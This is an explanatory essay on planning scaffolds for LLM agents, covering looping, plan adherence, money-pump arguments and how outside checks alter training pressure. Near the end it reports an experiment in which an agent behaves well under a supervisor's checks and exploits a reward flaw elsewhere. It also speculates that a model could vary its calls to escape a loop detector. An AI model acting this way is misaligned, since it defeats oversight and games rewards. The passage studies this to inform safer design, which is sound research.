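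Mehta and Datta caution against concluding that the model forgets its plan after one action. The two versions differ in length, word positions and conversation structure, so the contrast between them does not isolate the effect of the plan's content. The replay also includes the reasoning the agent wrote after making the plan. If that reasoning restates the plan, the version without the plan still contains some of its content, and the contrast shrinks even though the plan still matters.

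The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before each action, showed a contrast that grew to about 0.13 by the last actions measured. This result comes from 15 tasks with longer episodes, so it can't be compared directly with the Llama results.

Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 episodes in which another model judged that the agent had followed its plan poorly. In 74.2% of them, the contrast dropped below 0.05 before the agent first departed from the plan. This could be because a fading plan leads to drift, or because the contrast falls early in the Llama episodes generally and so would often drop before a departure anyway.

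### Keeping the plan and losing the rest

A separate test measured Llama-3.1-70B's success when the scaffold removed old messages from the history. The model made 150 runs under each of four policies, with five runs planned for each of 30 tasks.

| What the model could see | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Basic instructions and four recent messages ("naive eviction") | 22.0% |
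| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan didn't reverse any of the drop in success rate. The difference between 22.0% and 20.7% is only two runs out of 150. Mehta and Datta did not keep the table of per-task results, so they give no margins of error. The policies also left the model with different amounts of text, and naive eviction removed observations and actions along with the plan. The test therefore can't isolate the harm from losing the plan.

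It does suggest that an agent needs other parts of its history. A plan to heat a mug and put it on the desk is of little use if the agent no longer has a record of where it saw the mug or whether it has already heated it.

Coding agents similarly do worse when they lose old results. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested two coding agents on 100 tasks with parts of their history deleted. When the scaffold removed all older tool output, Trae agent solved 70 tasks, compared with an average of 74.6 normally. But its median run became 73% longer, and 29 runs reached the length limit. The agent apparently recovered much of the missing information by redoing work. When the scaffold also deleted older reasoning, Trae agent solved 32 fewer tasks and the other agent, Mini-SWE-agent, solved 14 fewer.

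### Explicit records of past actions

If forgotten actions cause loops, a scaffold could list those actions in the summary. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, and it did little to stop the loops.

| What the model could see | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% |
| Summary with a trace of executed calls | 52.0% |
| Summary with warnings about past actions | 54.0% |
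| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% |

Each of the three special summaries had one run of 300 tasks, so chance could account for their differences from the standard summary. Their loop rates all remained far above the rate with the full history. Retrieval memory, in which the scaffold looks up relevant parts of the old history, did better at 42.7%. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite episodes where compression occurred, the loop rate was 64.4% with a structured trace of actions and 47.1% with an ordinary summary.

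In a test of single actions, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B seldom repeats its latest call when it can see the record of that call. But an agent has many chances to repeat itself over a whole episode, and in 25.2% of the compressed runs it repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

A record alone is not enough, because how well the model uses it depends on the model's policy. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of loops from several environments, its loop rate with the action ledger fell from 62.7% to 11.3%.

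### How closely coding agents follow a plan

Agents also depart from plans that remain in their context. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). The scaffold's standard plan instructs the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch, but the scaffold does not enforce these four phases.

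Liu and colleagues score each run on three measures:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

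The overall score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before looking for the relevant code, then patches and validates, and also runs the project's existing tests, which are not in the plan. Coverage is 4/4, order is 3/4 and fidelity is 4/5, which gives a score of about 0.84.

The score counts only the first appearance of each phase, so high compliance doesn't rule out plan thrashing. An agent that alternates between patching and testing ten times can still score 1, even if it tries a different approach each time.

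Devstral-small went through the plan's phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, so a plan can help even an agent that follows it loosely. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the rate for all four. Liu and colleagues write that the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. Mehta and Datta's reminders helped very little by comparison, perhaps because their agent had also lost most of its history.

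Liu and colleagues found that deleting the reproduction or validation phase from the instructions often hurt performance more than removing the whole plan. Part of this effect has little to do with planning, because with the reproduction phase deleted, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs, and many of those runs ended early.

The standard plan can lead to loops. Without it, each model solved between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to solve with the plan. Between 4 and 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues repeated the runs to filter out chance. In the cases they inspected, the agent wrote an incorrect version of the bug test that the plan required, then kept patching the code and failing the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The models may have seen some of these solutions in training, so the comparison may overstate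 how well they work without a plan.

### Removing task lists and notes

A task list helps less when the agent can still see its whole history. *CP-Agent* (2025) tested a to-do tool on an agent that writes programs for constraint problems, where a solution has to satisfy many conditions at once. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 and attempted each problem three times with the tool and three times without.

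On easy problems, the tool raised average token use from 15,000 to 44,000 (tokens are the small units of text that a model processes). On hard problems, the number of successful runs fell from 52 out of 60 to 45, a difference small enough to be chance. The list helped with three hard problems that the agent had previously failed. But the scaffold never compressed the history, so the agent lost no history that the list could restore. The experiment tests the effect of writing a list and provides little evidence about builds that run over many sessions.

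Notes about a project may not help much either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving two coding agents a file of information about the code they had to change. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, the way the information was given made no measurable difference to correctness, though the study was too small to rule out effects of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Most failures happened because the agents could not write the repair, and the file did not give them that skill.

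Anthropic's tests are closer to the long jobs that plan files are meant for. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 in its three-agent scaffold and removed parts of the scaffold one at a time. The sprints were no longer needed, because the newer model kept a long build coherent without them. But without the planner, the generator started building before specifying the work and produced an application with fewer features.

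## Why following a plan can replace coherent preferences

A plan can prevent the losses that cyclic preferences cause, even if the preferences stay cyclic. Philosophers worked out how decades before language models used plan files, in a dispute over whether a person who sticks to a plan can escape a money pump.

### A money pump with three designs

Suppose a coding agent has 100 steps to write a program and can choose from three designs, A, B, and C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Finishing any design takes 40 steps. Switching to another takes ten, and each preference is strong enough that the agent would spend those steps to switch.

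The agent starts on A and always moves to the design it prefers to its current one.

| Switches so far | Current design | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 1 | C | 90 |
| 2 | B | 80 |
| 3 | A | 70 |
| 6 | A | 40 |
| 10 | C | 0 |

After ten switches the agent has used the whole budget and built nothing. If it remembered that finishing takes 40 steps, it would stop after the sixth switch and build A, but it would still have used 60 steps before starting a design it could have started at once.

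Such a cycle can arise from comparisons that each look sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who can take a stimulating job with low pay, a dull job with high pay, or one in between. When two jobs differ modestly in pay, Jay picks the more stimulating one. But he picks the dull job over the stimulating, low-paid one because the difference in pay is large. An agent that weighs the elegance of a design against its speed could form the same cycle.

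Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues from such losses that cyclic preferences are irrational. For this, he has to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. The table doesn't show this, because its agent treats every switch as if it were its last choice, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice.

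### Naive and sophisticated choice

A naive agent considers every available plan, picks one with a good result, and starts on it without asking whether it will follow through. When its preferences form a cycle, no design is best, because for each design there is another it prefers. Gustafsson therefore gives the naive agent a weaker rule, which permits A, B or C but excludes A with steps wasted. The agent may then plan to switch twice and build B. But once it reaches B, it prefers A with 70 steps left. The rule no longer excludes that option, because A with all 100 steps is no longer available, so the agent switches a third time.

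A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, a method called backward induction. This would stop the pump if each switch were available only once. The agent would foresee that moving from C to B leads to A with 70 steps left. It prefers C with 90 steps left, so it would switch once, to C, and stay there.

In a real project, though, a rejected design is usually still available on the next turn. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a pump that foresight cannot stop, because the exploiter is persistent. Gustafsson presents one in which the agent gets three chances to switch and a rejected offer comes back. Applied to the designs, it works like this:

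1. On the last chance, the agent will switch whatever design it has.
2. With two chances left, switching now will therefore take it two places round the circle, and waiting will take it only one. It prefers the design two places on, so it will switch.
3. With all three chances left, switching now leads back to A, and waiting leads to B. It prefers A, so it switches.

The agent ends up with A and 70 steps, even though it foresaw everything. The same reasoning applies to six or ten chances, as long as each preference is still worth ten steps.

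This version assumes that the agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, which Gustafsson finds doubtful. He relies instead on a pump with an early exit. Suppose the agent is working on A and has sketches of B and C in the repository. It can spend ten steps deleting the sketches, which commits it to A. If it keeps them, it can switch to B, and if it declines, it can then switch to C. It knows that it would take C over A at the end, so declining B would lead to C. It prefers B to C, so keeping the sketches would lead to B. And it prefers A to B, so it deletes the sketches and has A with 90 steps left. It could have had A with 100 by keeping the sketches and declining both switches.

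Deleting the sketches resembles Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, an example from Homer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Ulysses wants to sail home past the sirens, but he knows their song will make him want to stay. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and never gets home, while a sophisticated one has his crew tie him up. He reaches Ithaca somewhat humiliated, which he could have avoided if he had been able to trust himself to keep sailing.

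### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can sometimes rely on itself in this way. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the three-design example, it plans to build A, turns down every switch, and finishes with 60 steps to spare. Halfway through, it would still prefer C to A. Its preferences remain cyclic, but they no longer determine which design it builds.

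*Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. It is harder to say whether resolute choice makes sense for the agent itself. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a critical chapter, McClennen requires the agent to be able to defend the plan both when it adopts it and when it acts on it. His defence is that planning saves scarce resources, which the agent values at both times. In the example, the scarce resource is steps. A single switch to C looks worth ten of them, but an agent that allows itself this switch will probably allow itself the next one too. This defence is weakest at the last chance to switch, because no further switches can follow.

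### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature for what makes a resolute agent stay with A when it prefers C, and argues that none of them works as a reply to money-pump arguments.

| Approach | What keeps the agent on A | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers to leave | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational |
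| Revision | Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If it must give up its old preferences to escape, they still seem irrational |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan makes leaving impossible | This adds an option that the original problem did not contain |
| Second-order | A preference for steadfastness overrides the others | Such a preference belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason to care about the plan for its own sake |
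| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to leave | This doesn't help with a cycle, because the agent does prefer to leave |

These objections are about rationality, and a scaffold's designer can accept most of them. Gustafsson writes that his argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and he considers it irrelevant how rarely an agent would meet a money pump. A designer cares about both the likely effects and how often the problem occurs. An agent that finishes A is more useful to the designer than one that keeps switching, even if switching is the rational choice.

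But the approaches differ on whether the agent's preferences remain cyclic. Under the revision approach, the agent escapes the money pump because its preferences are no longer cyclic, at least while the plan lasts. Under the fine-grained approach, it may prefer "A, as planned" to "C, after abandoning the plan", and there may be no cycle among outcomes described this fully. The cycle clearly survives only if the agent acts against its preference, overrides it, or cannot act on it. A plan may therefore replace coherent preferences in one agent and create them in another, even though both build A in 40 steps.

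### When to reconsider a plan

A resolute agent also needs to know when to abandon a plan. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time and other resources. People settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in later, and these plans filter the options they consider. Someone who plans to fly home on Sunday evening and see a friend that afternoon won't consider taking the afternoon limousine to the airport. A coding agent that has settled on A can likewise ignore a library that only B would need.

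For Bratman, keeping a plan is the default, and new information doesn't always justify reconsidering it. Suppose the agent discovers that design B would take 12 fewer steps to build than design A. Switching takes ten steps, so the agent would save only two. If comparing the designs properly takes five steps, the agent does better not to compare them, even though the comparison would favor B. If B would take 30 fewer steps, switching would save 20, and the comparison is worth making.

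An agent can't work out every time whether to reconsider its plan without using up the resources it is trying to save. Bratman therefore thinks people rely mostly on habits of reconsideration, and that following a habit is reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run. But if dropping the plan would obviously be better, even after counting the time and effort of reconsidering, the agent must reconsider unless it has reason to distrust its own judgement. Otherwise it would be following the habit for its own sake, when the habit's only justification was its good results.

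The toxin puzzle shows how this restriction divides Bratman from McClennen. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you sick but not kill you. The money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink. McClennen's resolute agent forms the intention, gets the money and drinks the toxin. Bratman holds that by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink it, and that a rational person can foresee this and so cannot form the intention at midnight.

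Bratman's restricted view would apparently do little to help the agent with three designs. While the agent works on A, it is obvious to it that it prefers C, even if switching takes ten steps, so it would have to reconsider and would then switch. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman, in a later paper, criticized both resolute and sophisticated choice and proposed a no-regret condition. Roughly, an agent should keep a plan if it would later regret having dropped it. For an agent with cyclic preferences, the result depends on where it stops. It would regret leaving A if it went all the way round to A again, but not if it stopped at C.

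For artificial agents, however, Bratman suggests dropping the restriction. A designer can choose the policy for reconsidering plans that works best in the long run and build it in, even if it sometimes keeps the agent on a plan that it would obviously do better to abandon. Because the designer doesn't have to follow the policy, nobody has to accept a rule for its results and then follow it when breaking it would give better results. The stall counter in Magentic-One, which triggers a new plan after a set amount of failure, is a policy of this kind.

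### Incomplete preferences and the rule about rejected options

An agent can also go in circles without having cyclic preferences, if its preferences are incomplete. In an example from *Dynamic Choice*, Kay compares a six-day beach vacation with her children to a two-month painting course and finds neither better. Adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't make her prefer the vacation, as it would if she were indifferent, so she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap between the two options.

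Now suppose the coding agent has such a gap between designs A and B, and a difference of 20 steps is too small to close it. The agent starts with A and 100 steps left. It can switch to B, leaving 90 steps, and then back to A, leaving 80, without either switch going against its preferences. But A with 80 steps left is plainly worse than A with 100.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) proposes a rule that prevents this. Under the rule, an agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent left A with 100 steps, it turned that option down. A with 80 steps is worse, so the rule forbids going back, and the agent finishes B.

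Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which choices are coming, uses backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. This last condition means that if it prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. The proof goes as follows:

1. The agent turned down option X to move on. Since it could see ahead, at least one result it could still reach was not worse than X. Call this result G.
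2. The rule permits G. It could conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent preferred some forbidden result F to G.
3. F is forbidden because it is worse than X. If G were worse than F, then G would be worse than X too, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 fails if the preferences are cyclic. Suppose the agent with three designs follows the rule and moves from A with 100 steps to C with 90. It now prefers B with 80, but B is worse than the A it turned down, so the rule keeps it at C. If the agent gets the same choice again, the rule also forbids C, because C is worse than the B it just turned down, and no permitted option is left. A record of rejected options is enough for an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences, but an agent with cyclic preferences also needs a resolution.

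Gustafsson also gives a money pump for incomplete preferences, in which rationality requires the agent to accept a first trade that leaves it with a worse version of something it could have kept. The argument assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On this principle, once the agent has given up A with 100 steps, that loss is a sunk cost, and returning to A with 80 steps cannot be irrational. Thornley replies that the question for AI is what advanced agents will do, and that there is little reason to expect them to ignore the past when considering it protects them from loss and has no downside.

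One commenter on Thornley's post called its title plainly wrong because the theorems it discusses do concern coherence in a looser sense. The commenter also found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that, however one defines coherence, no theorem shows that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. The dispute over the title does not affect the proof about the rule, but the request for a realistic example is fair.

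### Why the rule needs a record

Two agents are both working on B with 90 steps left. One began with A and 100 steps, while the other began with B and never had the chance to build A. Both can now switch to A with 80 steps left. The rule forbids the switch only for the agent that began with A. Since the two agents' current situations are identical, no agent can follow the rule from its current situation alone.

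John Wentworth suggests a simpler rule that needs no such record, in which the agent switches only to an option it strictly prefers to the one it has. This also stops the agent from going from A to B and back, but Thornley points out that it can make an agent miss improvements. Suppose working on B would lead to an improved version of A that saves enough steps to make up for both switches. Thornley's rule allows the agent to switch to B, while Wentworth's keeps it on the original A because B alone is no better.

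*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that Gustafsson seems to leave out memory. He does allow his agents to remember the past, but he holds that it shouldn't affect their choices. For a language model, the distinction between forgetting the past and ignoring it can disappear, because once the scaffold removes a rejected option from the context, that option can't affect the model's choice unless a file preserves it.

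Each idea therefore needs a different part of the scaffold. The pairing is an inference, since none of these philosophers discusses plan files.

| Idea | What has to last | Part of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | The adopted plan | Plan file |
| Thornley's rule | Each rejected option, with the steps left at the time | Memory or a log of decisions |
| Bratman's habits of reconsideration | The conditions for reopening the plan | Orchestrator |
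| Ulysses tied to the mast | A barrier to leaving the plan | Code that refuses other actions |

A typical plan file records tasks and whether they are done. This helps an agent keep a resolution but not follow Thornley's rule, because neither a task list nor Git records a design that the agent rejected before writing any code. Even if the file did list rejected designs, the agent could overlook them, just as Qwen3-8B in Chen and colleagues' tests repeated calls that were still in its context.

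### Is an agent held to a plan from outside resolute?

McClennen's resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out. In a scaffold, the agent that carries out a plan often didn't make it. In Anthropic's long-running design, an initializer session writes the feature list, and later sessions with no memory of the first do the work. SWE-agent's developers wrote its standard plan. Only the simple to-do list, which the agent writes and follows within a single session, fits McClennen's description well.

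Gustafsson asks why an agent that now prefers C should care that it once decided on A. The question is even harder to answer for a session that never made the decision. Such a session may follow the plan simply because it was trained to follow instructions. The work would be just as steady, but the session would be closer to obeying an instruction than to sticking to its own decision.

Control over plan revisions can also sit outside the model. A plan file does little to constrain a model that can rewrite it at any time, because the model can change "build A" to "build C" and then follow the new plan faithfully. If only the orchestrator can change the plan, the file can keep the agent working on A, but the commitment to A then belongs to the whole system, and the model itself may lack it.

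An agent that cannot leave the plan isn't resolute in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of later "choice points" where the agent isn't really free to choose. This would change the problem, because the agent would make no decision at those points, just as Ulysses makes none when he passes the sirens tied to the mast. A scaffold that refuses every edit outside design A puts the model in the same position. Chen and colleagues' duplicate blocker did the same to Qwen3-8B. A model that could switch but keeps choosing to work on A is closer to being resolute.

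An outside observer may be unable to tell these cases apart. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that an agent that cycles through A, B and C forever may simply like that history of the world, and its preferences among whole histories may contain no cycle. Gustafsson limits this argument by counting only differences between outcomes that an agent can rationally care about. Deciding which differences those are requires a judgement about rationality, which an observer can't get from a log of the agent's actions.

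Steady work is just as ambiguous. Suppose a log shows an agent choosing design A and finishing it in 40 steps. At least four kinds of agent could have produced it:

- an agent that prefers A to both other designs
- an agent with cyclic preferences that keeps to its plan
- an agent with cyclic preferences whose scaffold refuses every switch
- an agent with a preferential gap between the designs that happened to start with A and had no reason to leave

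Only the first of these is sure to have a coherent ranking of the three designs, so steady conduct alone cannot reveal coherent preferences.

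## The case that outside checks weaken the training pressure

Outside checks may weaken the training pressure toward coherence because a reward that depends only on the result is the same whether the model or the scaffold kept the agent steady. When a scaffold breaks a loop and the agent goes on to succeed, the episode scores as well as one without a loop, so training stops pushing the model away from loops.

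The agent with three designs is an extreme case. Without the scaffold, it spends all 100 steps switching and earns nothing, while an agent with a coherent ranking finishes a design and earns the full reward, so training would favor coherence. If the scaffold blocks every switch, both agents finish design A in 40 steps and earn the same reward. Training then favors neither, and the cyclic preferences can persist.

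This argument, when applied to loop detection, is an inference from how rewards work. The closest published research concerns simpler agents, mostly in games and small simulated worlds, whose actions a supervisor or safety program can override.

### How much pressure a rescue removes

A short calculation shows how the pressure depends on the scaffold. Let p be the probability that an episode contains a loop. Let S₁ be the success rate of episodes with loops, and S₀ the success rate of episodes without them. The overall success rate is

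J = p × S₁ + (1 − p) × S₀

Training doesn't set p directly. It changes the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, so it is convenient to measure looping by its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). If z rises by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. The effect on success is therefore

dJ/dz = −p(1 − p) × (S₀ − S₁)

This is the gradient of success with respect to the log-odds of looping. Training on success moves the model in the direction that raises J, so a negative gradient pushes it away from looping and a gradient of zero doesn't push it either way.

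Chen and colleagues provide figures for the formula. Their untrained Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of CodeGym episodes when the scaffold summarized its history. On a separate set of CodeGym tasks, it solved 15% of the episodes with loops and 32% of those without. So p(1 − p) is 0.573 × 0.427, or about 0.245, and the gap in success is 0.17, which gives a gradient of −0.042. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 would therefore raise the loop rate by about 2.4 percentage points and lower the success rate by about 0.4 points.

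The table shows what happens to the gradient if the scaffold changes the result of looping episodes. The success rates after a rescue are invented.

| What happens to looping episodes | Their success rate | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold does nothing | 0.15 | −0.042 |
| The scaffold rescues some of them | 0.27 | −0.012 |
| The scaffold brings them level with the rest | 0.32 | 0 |
| The scaffold hands them to a stronger model | 0.40 | +0.020 |
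| The scaffold stops them and they score zero | 0 | −0.078 |

The partial rescue removes about 70% of the training pressure. The full rescue removes all of it, so the gradient is zero and the model's tendency to loop stays at the level set by earlier training.

OpenRouter's scaffold can respond to a loop by calling in a stronger model. If a developer trained the weaker model under a scaffold that did this, and looping episodes succeeded more often because of the help, the reward would push the weaker model toward looping instead of away from it.

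Under this formula, the pressure also fades as loops become rare, even without a scaffold. If the gap stayed at 0.17 but only 5% of episodes had loops, the gradient would be −0.008. A reward for success may therefore remove most loops and then do little about the rest.

### Scoring or dropping stopped episodes

A scaffold that ends looping episodes can strengthen the pressure or remove it, depending on how the training code treats those episodes. If they score zero, the gap widens to 0.32 and the pressure nearly doubles. But a developer may prefer to leave them out of the loss, because an episode the scaffold cut short doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded.

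Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. The scaffold stops four of them because they loop, and the other four score 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the training code drops the stopped attempts and averages the rest, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above it, and each failure is 0.25 below.

All four remaining attempts avoided looping. The successful one makes avoiding loops more likely with a weight of 0.75, and the three failures make it less likely with a total weight of 0.75. These effects cancel, so the gradient for looping is zero at any loop rate. Training can still reinforce what set the successful attempt apart from the failures.

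The result changes if the code drops the stopped attempts from the loss but still counts them as zeros in the average. The average is then 0.125, so the successful attempt is 0.875 above it and each failure is 0.125 below. The total is 0.5 in favor of avoiding loops. With the figures for Qwen3-8B, this method gives a gradient of about −0.045, slightly stronger than with no scaffold. The choice of average therefore determines whether a scaffold that stops loops also stops the model from learning to avoid them.

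### How much of the gap looping causes

For illustration only, the calculation assumes that looping causes the whole gap in success. Chen and colleagues found a gap in all six models they compared, and it was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Solved, with loops | Solved, without loops | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1% | 32.3% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2% | 52.3% | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 38.9% | 63.5% | 24.6 |
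| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 48.7% | 76.1% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.6% | 87.2% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.4% | 88.3% | 35.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 34.3% of these episodes, which would give a gradient of −0.081, about twice that of Qwen3-8B. If the gap were causal, a better model could be under more training pressure than a weak one even though it loops less, because it has more successes to lose.

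But task difficulty may explain part of the gap, and training methods that compare several attempts at the same task hold difficulty constant. The relevant gap for these methods, between looping and loop-free attempts at one task, may be much smaller than the gaps in the table.

Evidence on whether removing loops improves success is mixed. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own loops, its loop rate fell by 51.2 points. If loops caused the whole gap in success, success should have risen by about 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. On the same assumption, Qwen3-14B should have gained about 7 points, and it gained 7.2. The training also cut Qwen3-8B's steps per task from 15 to fewer than five, so harm from answering too early may have hidden a benefit from looping less.

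Training on success seems to reduce looping when no outside check interrupts the agent's loops. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate runs that solved their tasks, and its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 42.7%. They trained another copy on pairs of actions ranked by task outcome, in which the worse action was a random step from a failed run, and its loop rate fell to 34.7%. Neither method labeled any action as a loop.

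The gap in success between episodes with and without loops can explain this. At the rates used above, about 39% of solved episodes contain a loop, compared with 57% of all episodes, so a model that imitates solved episodes trains on fewer loops than it produces. If a scaffold fully closed that gap, 57% of solved episodes would contain loops, and imitating them would teach the model to loop about as often as before.

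However, part of the reduction comes from imitating runs that contain fewer loops. The agent loops less when it has its full history. When a third copy imitated those full-history runs, whether or not they succeeded, its loop rate fell to 43.7%, so a model can learn to loop less without any information about success.

The argument also requires that the scaffold prevents the agent from failing. The duplicate blocker barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate, so training behind it would probably leave most of the gap. Lee and Choi's loop recovery would remove somewhat more. The argument therefore applies most to the scaffolds that work best, such as one that lets a model finish a long build it would fail to complete alone.

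### Charging for each step

A developer can restore some training pressure by penalizing each action. Suppose the reward is 1 for success minus 0.01 per action. Even if a rescue made looping and non-looping episodes equally successful, Qwen3-8B's looping episodes would score 0.105 less because they take 10.5 more actions, and the gradient would be −0.026.

Intervening early also weakens this pressure. If the scaffold intervenes after two wasted actions, the difference in reward is only 0.02 and the gradient is −0.005. The penalty must also apply to calls that the scaffold refuses, or a model behind a duplicate blocker could keep proposing repeats without losing reward.

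A penalty on every step also applies to useful actions, so a model might learn to skip a test that would have revealed a fault. Penalizing detected loops is more precise, but it depends on what the detector counts as a loop.

### A model of overridden actions

Some learning algorithms adapt to outside checks, while others learn as if the checks didn't exist. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which do which. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, gets a reward and moves to another state. To this they add a rule for interventions:

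P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody intervenes, it equals the probability that the policy gives to a.

Suppose a policy repeats an old search with probability 0.6 and tries a new one with probability 0.4. If a guard replaces every repeat with the new search, the new search happens with probability 1, although the policy still favors the repeat. The rule can also depend on what the policy would do in other states, so it can represent a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

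Without interventions, several common learning objectives lead to the same best policy. With interventions, Langlois and Everitt proved that they come apart.

| What the algorithm learns | Example | Response to interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy earns the most reward in total | Evolution strategies | Adapts to all of them |
| The value of an action if the best available actions follow | Q-learning | Ignores them |
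| The value of an action if the policy's own choices follow | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
| The value of an action if the actions that really take place follow | Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later interventions but ignores one on the current action |

Evolution strategies try out variants of a policy and keep those that score well. The score already reflects any effect of the guard, so the method adapts to the guard without needing separate information about it.

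Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state. It looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. When a guard replaces an action, the algorithm updates the value of the action that took place. The equation doesn't include the intervention rule, so the algorithm learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened.

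Q-learning is a partial exception to the claim that outside checks weaken the training pressure. A Q-learning agent could train with a guard in place and still learn that a repeated search is useless. But the proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to try every action in every state again and again. A guard that always blocks repeats prevents this, because the agent never finds out what a repeat leads to.

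### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment where a supervisor tries to catch bad behaviour before it matters. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| Place | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
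| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy would exploit there. To make the agent explore, the environment sends it to the opposite place 10% of the time. Each algorithm trained for ten million steps, and all 100 runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality |
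|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit |

The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents kept getting caught and earned a reward close to −3. They never adapted, because their learning rules don't account for the supervisor. The Empirical Sarsa agent accounted for the supervisor stopping it in reality, so it stayed in simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of about 1.

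Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw in the reward where doing so gains the most. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

A loop detector could produce a similar result, though this is an inference. Suppose a training method finds the highest-scoring policy, and the scaffold stops any episode where it detects a loop and scores it zero. The model could learn to stop looping, or it could learn to vary its calls just enough to escape detection, if that were easier and the disguised loops did little harm to its score. In the second case, training would put strong pressure on the model to avoid detection rather than to stop looping.

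### What carries over to language models

Extending these results to language models also requires an inference, because Langlois and Everitt's proofs don't cover policy-gradient methods. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses these methods, which raise or lower the probability of actions according to the reward that followed. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in one small game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the intervention rule favored whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with 0.55 for evolution strategies and −0.46 for the other three methods. They left a precise account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work.

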